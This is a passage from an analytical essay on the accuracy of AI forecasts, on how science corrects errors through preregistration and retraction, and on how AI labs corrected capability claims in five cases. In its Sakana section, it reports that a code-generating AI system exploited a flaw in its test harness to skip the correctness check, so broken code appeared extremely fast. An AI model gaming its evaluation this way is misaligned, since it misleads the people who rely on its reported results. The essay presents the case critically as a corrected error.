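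"Almost everyone" is also a little too strong, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged that the median forecasts in AI Digest's survey mostly looked "pretty good". The participants followed AI keenly, which suggests that knowing the subject may matter more than having a forecaster's title or running a company.

The choice of outcome can reverse the verdict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes in their own research. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The figures implied by AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as either company's horizon. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months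 of progress, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

Naam's comparison doesn't show that the benchmark forecasts were wrong about benchmarks. AI 2027 predicted METR's measure, and its predictions were close through 2025. Real research tasks are also messier than test questions, and people may give AI different tasks from the ones it does best. But most readers care about real work, and anyone who had taken the benchmark forecasts as predictions about everyday research would have expected far too much. They could reasonably conclude that the supposedly slow superforecasters had better judgment.

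The AI Futures Project and executives both predicted progress too early, and their errors can be roughly compared on one scale. The AI Futures Project first estimated that AI was moving at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario, and later at 70% to 90%. At those rates, an event that the scenario puts a year away would take about 13 to 18 months, so the scenario's timing was off by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Todd's rule implies a factor of 1 to 3 for executives. The AI Futures Project, which kept score, was probably closer, even though it had no access to any company's unreleased systems.

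This is weak evidence that keeping score helps, because the two groups predicted different things and the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. Before they published a record, its authors had also thought harder about AI timelines than almost anyone. To isolate the effect of keeping score, someone would have to compare executives who do it with executives who don't, but none of the executives discussed here publishes a running record.

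Outsiders could also get some of the information that gives executives their advantage. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would rule out the people with the most information. But they also want AI companies to measure how much of their research AI is doing, in a standard, shareable form. If companies shared these measurements, an independent panel could work from some of the same facts as the executives.

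## What advance commitment and error correction have done for science

Nobody can yet compare AI executives who make checkable predictions and publicly correct their errors with executives who don't, but scientists have tried both practices on a large scale. Since the early 2000s, many medical researchers have had to register their plans before publishing results. Some psychologists have registered theirs since about 2013, and journals have withdrawn faulty papers for decades. Advance commitment has probably changed what scientists report, at least where somebody enforces it. Voluntary correction has done less, because few of the scientists who lose faith in a finding say so in public.

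### How scientists commit themselves

Researchers can analyse a finished experiment in many ways, such as leaving out unusual participants, combining measurements or switching to another statistical test. If they try enough of these, one will probably look statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time.

Researchers can report results selectively without meaning to mislead anyone. The psychologist Stefan Schmukle tested whether men's finger proportions were related to how masculine they implicitly felt. He had two measures of each, so he could make four comparisons, and only one was significant. He thought of good reasons to prefer that pair of measures and reported only that result. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) includes his later account, in which he says the finding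 was very likely false. Four independent tests have a 19% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 5% for a single test. Schmukle's measures overlapped, so his chance was somewhat lower.

Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before seeing any data, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the variables, the number of participants, the rules for excluding them, the procedure and the statistical analysis. She stores this plan on an independent public website, which dates it and prevents later changes. Readers of the paper can then check whether she followed it.

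In a Registered Report, the journal also commits itself in advance. The researcher submits her plan before collecting data, and reviewers judge the question and the methods. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided she follows the plan. After the study, reviewers check that she did so and that her conclusions fit the data. She can add unplanned analyses if she labels them as such.

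### What happened to positive results

If researchers had been picking out favourable results, committing to a plan in advance should make such results rarer. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared Registered Reports with ordinary psychology papers and recorded whether the data supported each paper's first hypothesis. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. All the trials published after a public registry opened in 2000 had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had. Other researchers paired 193 psychology studies that used ordinary preregistration with 193 similar studies that had no advance plan.

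| Result counted as positive | No advance commitment | Advance commitment |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis supported (Registered Reports) | 96% of 152 papers | 44% of 71 papers |
| Benefit on the main outcome (heart trials) | 57% of 30 trials | 8% of 25 trials |
| Average share of tests with a positive result (ordinary preregistration) | 68% in 193 studies | 69% in 193 studies |

The 96% is hard to explain without selective reporting, however good psychologists' hypotheses are. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses is true, a study has a chance $w$ of detecting a true effect (its statistical power), and a false hypothesis looks true 5% of the time. The share of positive results should then be

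$$\pi w + 0.05(1-\pi)$$

Even if every hypothesis is true, the share of positive results only equals the power, $w$, so 96% positive results would require 96% power. As Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology*, psychology studies are known for having much less. The figure for Registered Reports is easier to believe, because with 90% power it would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

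The format may not account for the whole gap. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, though even among the other 30, only half of the first hypotheses were supported. Researchers who choose this format may also be more careful than average, and guaranteed publication may encourage researchers to test riskier ideas.

Ordinary preregistration made no visible difference to the share of positive results, though the researchers counted results differently in the two groups, which may have hidden a difference. Preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 people compared with 116), which should make their results more reliable. Preregistration still leaves journals free to reject a dull result and researchers free not to submit it, so we would expect it to do less than a Registered Report.

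### The heart trials

The fall in favourable results in the heart trials is too large to be luck, but many other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some of them as explanations. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later drugs didn't face tougher comparisons. Drug companies supported nearly all of the later trials, which should have made favourable results more common. But routine care had improved, which may have left less for a new treatment to add, and the heart institute had become much more involved in designing the trials.

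The earlier trials also more often measured something easier to change than survival, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials did so, compared with four of the 25 later ones. This difference explains little of the fall, because among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 did afterwards.

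A better clue comes from the other measurements in the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that they hadn't registered as their main outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the purpose of the trial. These extra benefits needn't mean that the treatments worked. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one measure, so across 20 independent measures the chance of at least one is

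$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 0.40$$

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. All of the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so no analysis of these 55 trials could separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but nobody knows how much.

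### Plans that nobody checks

A public plan restrains a researcher only if someone compares it with the finished paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, made this comparison for papers that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They found 38 plans but set aside 11 that were hard to identify or lacked basic details, such as the planned analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the paper didn't fully disclose.

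Some departures from the plan were harmless. One team mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80 and disclosed it. But 13 studies changed their statistical analysis without full disclosure, and 12 changed their rules for excluding people. Either change can produce a false positive. In autism research, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four preregistered papers, or 28% of those examined, kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

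Medicine has had compulsory registration for longer and still has this problem. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined checks of more than 6,000 studies, almost all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% had changed a main outcome. Many of the checks didn't record whether the researchers disclosed the change, so the share of studies with an undisclosed change must be lower. More recently, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major changes in 27% of 285 registered trials on digestive and liver diseases. Most often, the researchers measured the outcome at a different time from the one they had registered.

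Pointing out such changes after publication doesn't reliably get them corrected. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over several weeks. The trials had left out 354 planned outcomes and silently added 357 others, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months. Warning reviewers before publication may not help either, since sending them the registered plans brought no improvement in one trial.

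If outsiders can read a study's plan, they can check whether the researchers followed it. In 2023 the Center for Open Science, an organisation that promotes preregistration, announced a paper reporting that psychology experiments replicate well, meaning that repeating them gives the same result, when researchers use rigorous methods. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, challenged the paper's account of its own planning. The journal retracted it in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months, as Jessica (2024) wrote in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the journal's notice, which listed among its reasons a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim". The paper had described these as preregistered. Even people campaigning for advance commitment had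 described their own inaccurately, and the record changed only after outsiders challenged it.

### How errors come to light

Retraction means that a journal formally withdraws a paper, usually leaving it online with a notice. An outsider often prompts the retraction. Retraction Watch's *Cheers to 2025* reports that the medical journal *The BMJ* retracted a trial on ways of giving drugs during cardiac arrest after an expert questioned how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. The journal had published the trial in July 2024, so the error went uncorrected for more than a year while other papers cited it.

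Sometimes outsiders find an error by accident. A colleague of the psychologists Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine wanted to use their public data in a statistics workshop and noticed a flaw in the main analysis. Jones and DeBruine spent a couple of days checking it, found that their key result was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. If they had kept the data private, the colleague could not have found the flaw.

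Authors also find their own errors, often when they try to build on their earlier work. Julia Strand had published evidence that people need less effort to understand speech in noise if they watch a circle that pulses with the voice. While trying to repeat the experiment, she discovered that her program had a delay in the trials without the circle. The delay had slowed people's responses in those trials and produced the whole effect. She told the journal, which published a corrected article and linked the original to it.

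Retractions usually take much longer than these two authors did. Furman, Jensen and Murray put the average delay at under two years in a 2012 study of biomedical papers, and Steen, Casadevall and Fang put it at almost three years in 2013. Both averages leave out errors that nobody has found yet, so they understate the delay.

Retraction is also rare, although it has become more common. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of two to eight retractions per 10,000 papers and a yearly rate above 20 per 10,000 in 2022. By January 2026 the Retraction Watch database (2026) held more than 63,000 retractions. A chart in The Scientist shows a peak in 2023, when journals retracted almost 8,000 papers in the health and life sciences. Much of that year's increase came from one publisher, Hindawi, retracting large batches of fake or compromised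 papers.

A high retraction rate can mean that a field makes many errors or that it looks hard for them. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) argues that retractions tell us almost nothing about the wider literature, and estimates that 40% to more than 80% of that literature is unreliable. That range is pessimistic but not absurd, since *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* retested claims from 164 papers and only about half of the papers held up. An honest study can fail to replicate because of bad luck, and its journal has no reason to retract it. But if even one paper in 20 contained a serious error, a retraction rate of 0.2% would mean that only one in 25 of those papers was retracted.

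### Whether other scientists notice

Retraction changes what scientists cite. *Does Science Self-Correct?*, by Clancy, describes a study in which Furman and colleagues compared retracted papers with neighbouring papers in the same journals and found that citations to the retracted papers fell quickly. But the citations that continue are mostly uncritical. In 2021, Hsiao and Schneider examined about 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction and found that only 5% mentioned the retraction.

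Failed replications have a weaker effect, perhaps because the original paper normally stays online with no notice of the failure. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) followed 80 papers that three large projects had retested. The papers that failed received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap didn't change significantly after the projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

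Experts who bet on the retests beforehand predicted fairly well which papers would fail. Many scientists therefore had doubts that readers of the published papers could not see. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, which would explain why the doubtful papers also attracted more attention. AI commentary has a similar problem, since bold claims spread further than cautious ones.

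Two other studies looked at whether citations fall after a failed replication. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) estimated that a failure reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a success, but the effect was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the papers citing the original studies also cited the replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) took 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each one's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citation trend. It estimated a fall of 14%, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the fall grew over time.

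These findings conflict less than they seem to. Von Hippel had fewer than half as many papers as Clark and colleagues, and could easily have missed a fall of the size they found. Their larger sample makes a modest effect more likely than none. But they couldn't tell whether the failed replications or other criticism of the same papers caused the fall.

A fall of 14% looks small beside the change in belief that a good replication should cause. Suppose a reader gives a finding a 50% chance of being true, and a replication would detect a true effect 90% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the replication fails, the chance that the finding is true drops to

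$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10$$

Citations are a crude measure of belief, because people also cite papers for their methods or to criticise them. Researchers therefore asked psychologists directly about their beliefs, before and after four replication projects. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021) reports that the psychologists changed their minds as much as they had said they would, though less than they should have according to a statistical model. Specialists who follow the replications therefore probably learn more than the citations suggest, but a newcomer who reads only the original paper does not benefit.

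Replications can contain errors too, and these also go uncorrected. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* describes data problems in several replications from a famous project. The original studies' authors found them and wrote replies, which are now in the project's online files, but the project still lists the replications as failures.

### Errors that authors keep to themselves

The Loss-of-Confidence Project began after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported in a well-known paper. Rohrer and colleagues invited other psychologists to make similar statements about their own work. They accepted statements only from authors who had lost confidence in their main result because of problems with the study's design or analysis and who took responsibility for the errors. The project's website had about 4,700 page views and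 the public reacted warmly, but the team received statements about only 13 studies.

Several of these statements described choices that no reader could have detected. Simine Vazire wrote that, for an article since cited 740 times, she had run many more analyses than she reported, picked the most striking results, and made up the story to fit them afterwards. Christopher Chabris had tried several rules for discarding unusual responses from chess masters and kept an uncommon one that suited his hypothesis. An outsider might eventually have shown that these findings were weak by repeating the experiments, but that would have taken much more work than it took the author to write a paragraph. An AI company's staff have the same advantage over outsiders when they know how many tests they ran before publishing the best score.

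The team also anonymously surveyed 316 scientists, mostly in Europe and the United States. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. The most common reason, cited by 52% of those who had lost confidence, was that they had used questionable practices such as selective reporting. Only 17% of the cases were on public record, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post with no direct link to the original article. These percentages imply that about 139 of the scientists surveyed had lost confidence in a finding and about 115 of them had never said so publicly.

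The survey spread through online groups and mailing lists for scientists, several of which focus on research methods. People with doubts about their own work may have been more likely to answer, so the 44% could be too high. But people interested in such a survey are probably also more willing than average to admit an error, so the true rate of public correction may be lower than 17%.

Respondents who had kept quiet could give more than one reason. Most (68%) said they didn't feel sure enough. Another 46% thought a correction unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. A quarter said they had no suitable place to publish a correction. Only 24% said they worried about how others would see it.

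Advance commitment could help with the most common reason. Scientists seldom decide beforehand what would make them give up a finding, so they can remain unsure about it for years. Someone who has published a checkable claim has already said what would make it wrong, so they have much less to be unsure about when the deadline passes. Commitment may therefore improve correction as well as reporting, although the survey didn't test this.

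### Newsletters and company blogs

Evidence from science supports advance commitment more clearly than voluntary correction. But the best evidence for commitment comes from Registered Reports, where the journal also commits in advance, and from the heart trials, where funders and journals insisted on registration. There is much less evidence for plans that authors can quietly ignore. Both comparisons also measure how often researchers report success, which is only an indirect measure of accuracy.

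A journal is independent of the people who write for it, so it can promise to publish their failures or retract a paper over their objections. A newsletter writer is usually author, editor and publisher at once. A company blog may have editors, but they work for the company whose claims they edit. Either can also change an old post unnoticed unless a reader has saved a copy. For these writers, the closest equivalent of a Registered Report would be to give a forecast and its test to an outside publication that promises to print the result whatever it is.

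Selective reporting has close equivalents in AI commentary. When Amodei said that his forecast about code had come true "on many teams", he did roughly what a medical researcher does when changing the main outcome after seeing the data. OpenAI likewise defined an "intern-level" assistant only after it had set the goal. Commentators can also leave inconvenient claims off the lists they grade.

Correction ought to be easier outside science. A blogger can add a note to the top of a post within minutes and email it to everyone who received the original. She doesn't have to persuade journal editors, and she often has no co-authors who might take offense. But on a company blog, several people may have to approve the wording, and an admission may matter to customers and investors.

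Forecasts are also easier to check than scientific findings, because checking them doesn't take a second experiment. Even among highly cited clinical studies, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a suitable replication for only 24 of 89. To check a forecast about a public benchmark, someone only needs to look up the score after the deadline. Claims about what an AI system can do now, such as those in OpenAI's report on its research agents, are much more like scientific findings, because outsiders often can't check them without the company's private data.

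## How AI laboratories and researchers correct capability claims

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI system. The next day it withdrew three of them, and by the end of the week it had revised 14 others. A year earlier, OpenAI staff had announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found solutions that others had already published. They admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

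A correction helps readers most if it comes quickly, explains what went wrong, leaves the original claim visible and reaches the people who saw that claim. Who found the error also matters, because a company that relies on outsiders to find errors will miss the ones outsiders can't see.

### One sign error, three withdrawals

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts covered 372 families of results and that OpenAI said it had given the system about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). By that count, the system fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Publishing the number of attempts was a good defence against the kind of selective reporting that made psychology papers look successful. But OpenAI released the prompts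 for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders could not have repeated most of the attempts even with access to the system.

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release because of a single sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Those two may have contained no errors of their own.

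Errors spread easily through a collection whose papers build on each other. Suppose that each paper has a 2% chance of containing a fatal error. A paper that relies on four others fails if any of the five is wrong, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or nearly five times the risk of a paper that stands alone. In ordinary publishing, different authors and journals control the dependent papers. OpenAI controlled the whole collection, so it could withdraw the dependent papers at the same time.

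It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff or an outside mathematician noticed the error. The file name of one withdrawn paper, on a question related to the Hodge conjecture (another Millennium Prize problem), includes the date 18 September. If the system wrote the paper then, OpenAI had more than two weeks to find a problem that was found within a day of publication.

The 14 revisions varied in importance. OpenAI repaired some proofs, corrected some statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one old citation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (金融界, 2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in frontier mathematics.

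OpenAI recorded the changes in a public log, explained the gap in each withdrawn paper and promised to keep every earlier version public. Readers can therefore see what it first claimed and why it changed its mind. The correction was far quicker than the two or three years that journals typically take to retract a paper, but that comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because on 7 October it could only have corrected errors that somebody had found within a day.

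The explanations cover the mathematics of the error. To judge the other 719 papers, readers would also need to know why the checks before release missed it. Retraction Watch and 金融界 both covered the withdrawals within three days, but many people who heard about the 722 papers probably never heard about the three withdrawals.

Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. A group that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI said nobody had asked for this work and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, reposted the statement. Constantin reports that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results. If experts refuse to check the manuscripts, OpenAI will learn of fewer errors to correct, however many the manuscripts contain.

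### What the computer-checked proofs covered

OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before, so a proof it has accepted can't contain a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language.

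*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of OpenAI's mathematical results, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning was fair, but it was vague as a forecast because either one misprint or a hundred broken proofs would have made it true. OpenAI could have said how many withdrawals it expected in the first month.

The withdrawals are almost no evidence that Lean prevents errors; the reason to trust it is how it works. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so even if the checks were useless, a single error would have had roughly a 55% chance of appearing in a paper without it. The three withdrawals had one cause, so they count as a single error. Three independent errors would all have appeared in such papers about 17% of the time, which would be slightly stronger evidence.

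Lean can show that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena illustrates the difference with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Leaving out the word "positive" makes the statement false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept the false statement as valid code but would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a hard statement easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept the proof.

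Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, so it had nothing to retract. But a reader who assumed that "comes with Lean code" meant a computer had checked the main theorem would have been wrong about one time in eight.

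Leech and colleagues counted 42% of the results as having a complete Lean certificate, but said four days after the release that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena wrote that people still hadn't checked this systematically, though there was no reason to expect the checks to fail.

Such checks can take a lot of work, and publishing everything doesn't guarantee scrutiny if few outsiders have the time or computing power to do them. A person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the theorem means in another AI-written proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could run the check only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

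### The ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website listing which are still open. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports.

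The two descriptions sound alike, but only Sellke's was accurate. "Open" on the website meant Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which is useful but much less surprising than solving the problems.

Bloom quickly replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. Weil acknowledged the error and said that he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News. The correction was prompt and public, but it depended on luck, because Bloom, the one person who knew exactly what "open" meant on the website, happened to see the claim and object.

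By the time The Decoder covered the episode, most of the original posts had been deleted. Deleting a false post stops it from misleading new readers, but it doesn't correct the impression of people who have already read it. It also makes the speaker's track record harder to reconstruct. Weil's exact words survive mainly because journalists quoted them. If he had left the post up with a correction attached, anyone who followed an old link would have found both.

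Some critics overstated their case. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, it had found references to other people's solutions, so "as its own" seems unfair. Bloomberg later corrected the column too and added the word "Correct" to the headline, but readers can't learn from that word what changed.

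The larger risk was that readers would draw the wrong conclusion about the future. Weil's claim was false, and it stayed false when AI began solving open problems the next year. But someone who concluded from the embarrassment that such results were decades away would have been badly surprised in September 2026, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The correction weakened the evidence for one claimed ability in October 2025, so readers should have lowered their forecasts only by about as much as Weil's post had raised them.

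### The wrong curve in AI 2027

The AI 2027 team published a graph of how METR's time horizon would grow, with a curve that was supposed to show their timelines model's prediction. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model and pointed out that the curve didn't match it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two members of the team, acknowledge that the graph contained an error. They have since shown the original and corrected curves on one graph and replaced the model.

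titotal had a deeper objection, which redrawing the curve couldn't answer. One of the model's main assumptions was that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, an unlimited number of doublings takes

$$d + 0.9d + 0.81d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-0.9} = 10d$$

If the first doubling in task length takes four and a half months, AI could do tasks of any length within 45 months, regardless of the length it starts from. AI that could manage only two-minute tasks in 2025 would reach unlimited ones on the same day as AI that could already manage hour-long tasks.

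The choice of curve has a large effect on how accurate the forecast looks, even with the same AI systems and test results. The time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors originally drew, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model. Progress that was forecast to take a year would take about 18 months at the first rate and slightly less than a year at the second.

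The grade of 1.04 is the right one for judging the model itself. But most readers saw the graph and never ran the model, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what Lifland and Kokotajlo told the public. They published both figures, which matters more than usual because the correction improved their own result. They add that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, the grade would have fallen between the two.

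The correction has a small effect on the scenario's overall grade, but the error mattered much more to people who remembered only the graph. If the time horizon is one of the 15 equally weighted predictions, replacing 1.04 with 0.66 lowers their average from 75% to about 72%.

### A speed-up that was a slowdown, and a slowdown that faded

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors, and said this code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Programmers on X tried the code and found that some of it was wrong. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a huge speed-up. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, noted that Sakana had run its own tests twice and got very different results, which should have been a warning.

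Within days, Sakana explained that its system had found a flaw in the testing program. In some cases the flaw let code avoid the check for correct answers, so code that skipped the work could look extremely fast. The company apologised and promised to revise its paper. The correction was good, but Sakana should have doubted the claim sooner, since a hundredfold gain over code that specialists have tuned for years is more likely to be a measurement error than a discovery. Outsiders caught the problem quickly because Sakana had published the code.

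METR revised its estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed after collecting new data. In its early 2025 trial, 16 open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. In February 2026, METR reported results from a second trial, begun in August 2025. Programmers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both intervals included no effect.

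METR warned that these figures probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI would presumably have helped a lot with those tasks. METR announced that it would redesign the experiment.

The second trial doesn't show that the first was wrong, since AI had improved and programmers had become more used to it. Strictly, METR issued an update rather than a public correction, because it didn't say that its original claim had been false. Anyone who quoted the 19% slowdown in 2026 as a fact about current AI would have been misusing METR's result.

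| Claim | Who found the problem | Time until the response | Is the original visible? | Did the speaker explain the cause? | Did the response reach the first audience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Unclear | Under a day | Yes | Yes, for the mathematics | Partly, through the log and the press |
| Erdős posts | The website's owner | Days | Mostly deleted | Yes, briefly | Partly, mostly through the press |
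| AI 2027 graph | An outside critic | Months | Yes, beside the corrected curve | Partly | Probably not most of it |
| Sakana's speed-up | Outside programmers | Days | Partly | Yes | Partly, on the same social network |
| METR's slowdown | METR | About seven months | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Outsiders found the problem in at least three of the five cases, and in all three they had something public to check: a list of problems, a model or some code.

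### Why a count of corrections misleads

It would be convenient to rank laboratories by how often they correct themselves, but a high count is as ambiguous as a high retraction rate. The expected number of public corrections is

$$C = N \times e \times f \times a$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $e$ is the share that are wrong, $f$ is the share of errors that somebody finds, and $a$ is the share of those that the laboratory admits. A laboratory can have a high count because it makes many errors, because people check its work or because it is candid.

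Suppose two laboratories each publish 200 claims, 10% of which are wrong. The open laboratory publishes its code and data, so people find 80% of its errors. The closed one publishes only summaries, so people find 20%. Both admit three quarters of the errors people find. The table adds a third laboratory that is as open as the first but makes a quarter as many errors.

| | Open laboratory | Closed laboratory | Open and more accurate laboratory |
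|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Errors found | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Public corrections | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 8 | 17 | 2 |

The open laboratory issues four times as many corrections as the closed one, although their original claims were equally accurate. After the open laboratory withdraws 12 bad claims, about 4% of its remaining claims are wrong, compared with 9% for the closed laboratory. A reader who chose the closed laboratory because it issues fewer corrections would rely on less accurate claims. The closed laboratory issues the same number of corrections as the third one, which made far fewer errors.

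A laboratory's willingness to admit errors can change its number of corrections just as easily. If the open laboratory admitted only a quarter of the errors that people found, it would issue four corrections instead of 12, leaving 16 errors uncorrected. With fewer corrections, its reputation might improve even though its published claims would be less accurate.

Errors are hard to count even in a single episode. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts, or about 42 per 10,000, roughly twice the yearly retraction rate for scientific papers in 2022. But the three withdrawals had one cause, and counting them as one error gives about 14 per 10,000, which is below the rate for journals. Neither figure measures OpenAI's accuracy, because journal papers have usually been through peer review, experts looked at OpenAI's manuscripts unusually quickly, and more errors may yet turn up.

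A random audit would be more informative. If an outside team thoroughly checked 50 randomly chosen claims from each laboratory, it should find about five errors at each of the first two. The sample would be too small to reveal modest differences, but the audit wouldn't penalise the laboratory that had published its code. The closed laboratory would have to give the auditors access to its private data.

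When nobody can check a claim with certainty, two independent teams can still estimate how many errors they have both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{E} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the first team finds ten errors and the second finds eight, four of which the first had also found. The second team caught four of the first team's ten, so it seems to catch about 40% of errors. If its eight errors are 40% of the total, there are about 20. This estimate will be too low if some errors are obvious and others are very hard to see, because both teams will find the obvious ones. It is still better than assuming that the 14 errors they found were the only ones.

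### Whether people who correct more are more accurate

There is no good evidence that laboratories or commentators make more accurate claims if they correct themselves more often. The five cases here can't show it, because in each one somebody found a problem and the speaker responded. They leave out speakers who ignored equally serious errors or whose errors nobody noticed.

In forecasting tournaments, people who revised their forecasts often ended up more accurate. This is only weak evidence about public corrections, because the forecasters were updating estimates before the outcome was known and could improve their scores by doing so. An executive who admits a false claim gets no such reward, so the habit of revising may not extend to executives.

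OpenAI staff announced the Erdős results in social media posts without checking what "open" meant. For a second release a year later, the company consulted an independent group of mathematicians, warned readers about unchecked proofs, supplied Lean code and set up a procedure for revisions. OpenAI seems to have learned from the earlier embarrassment, but the difference may have little to do with it, because the second release was a planned company announcement and the first was a few people posting on X.

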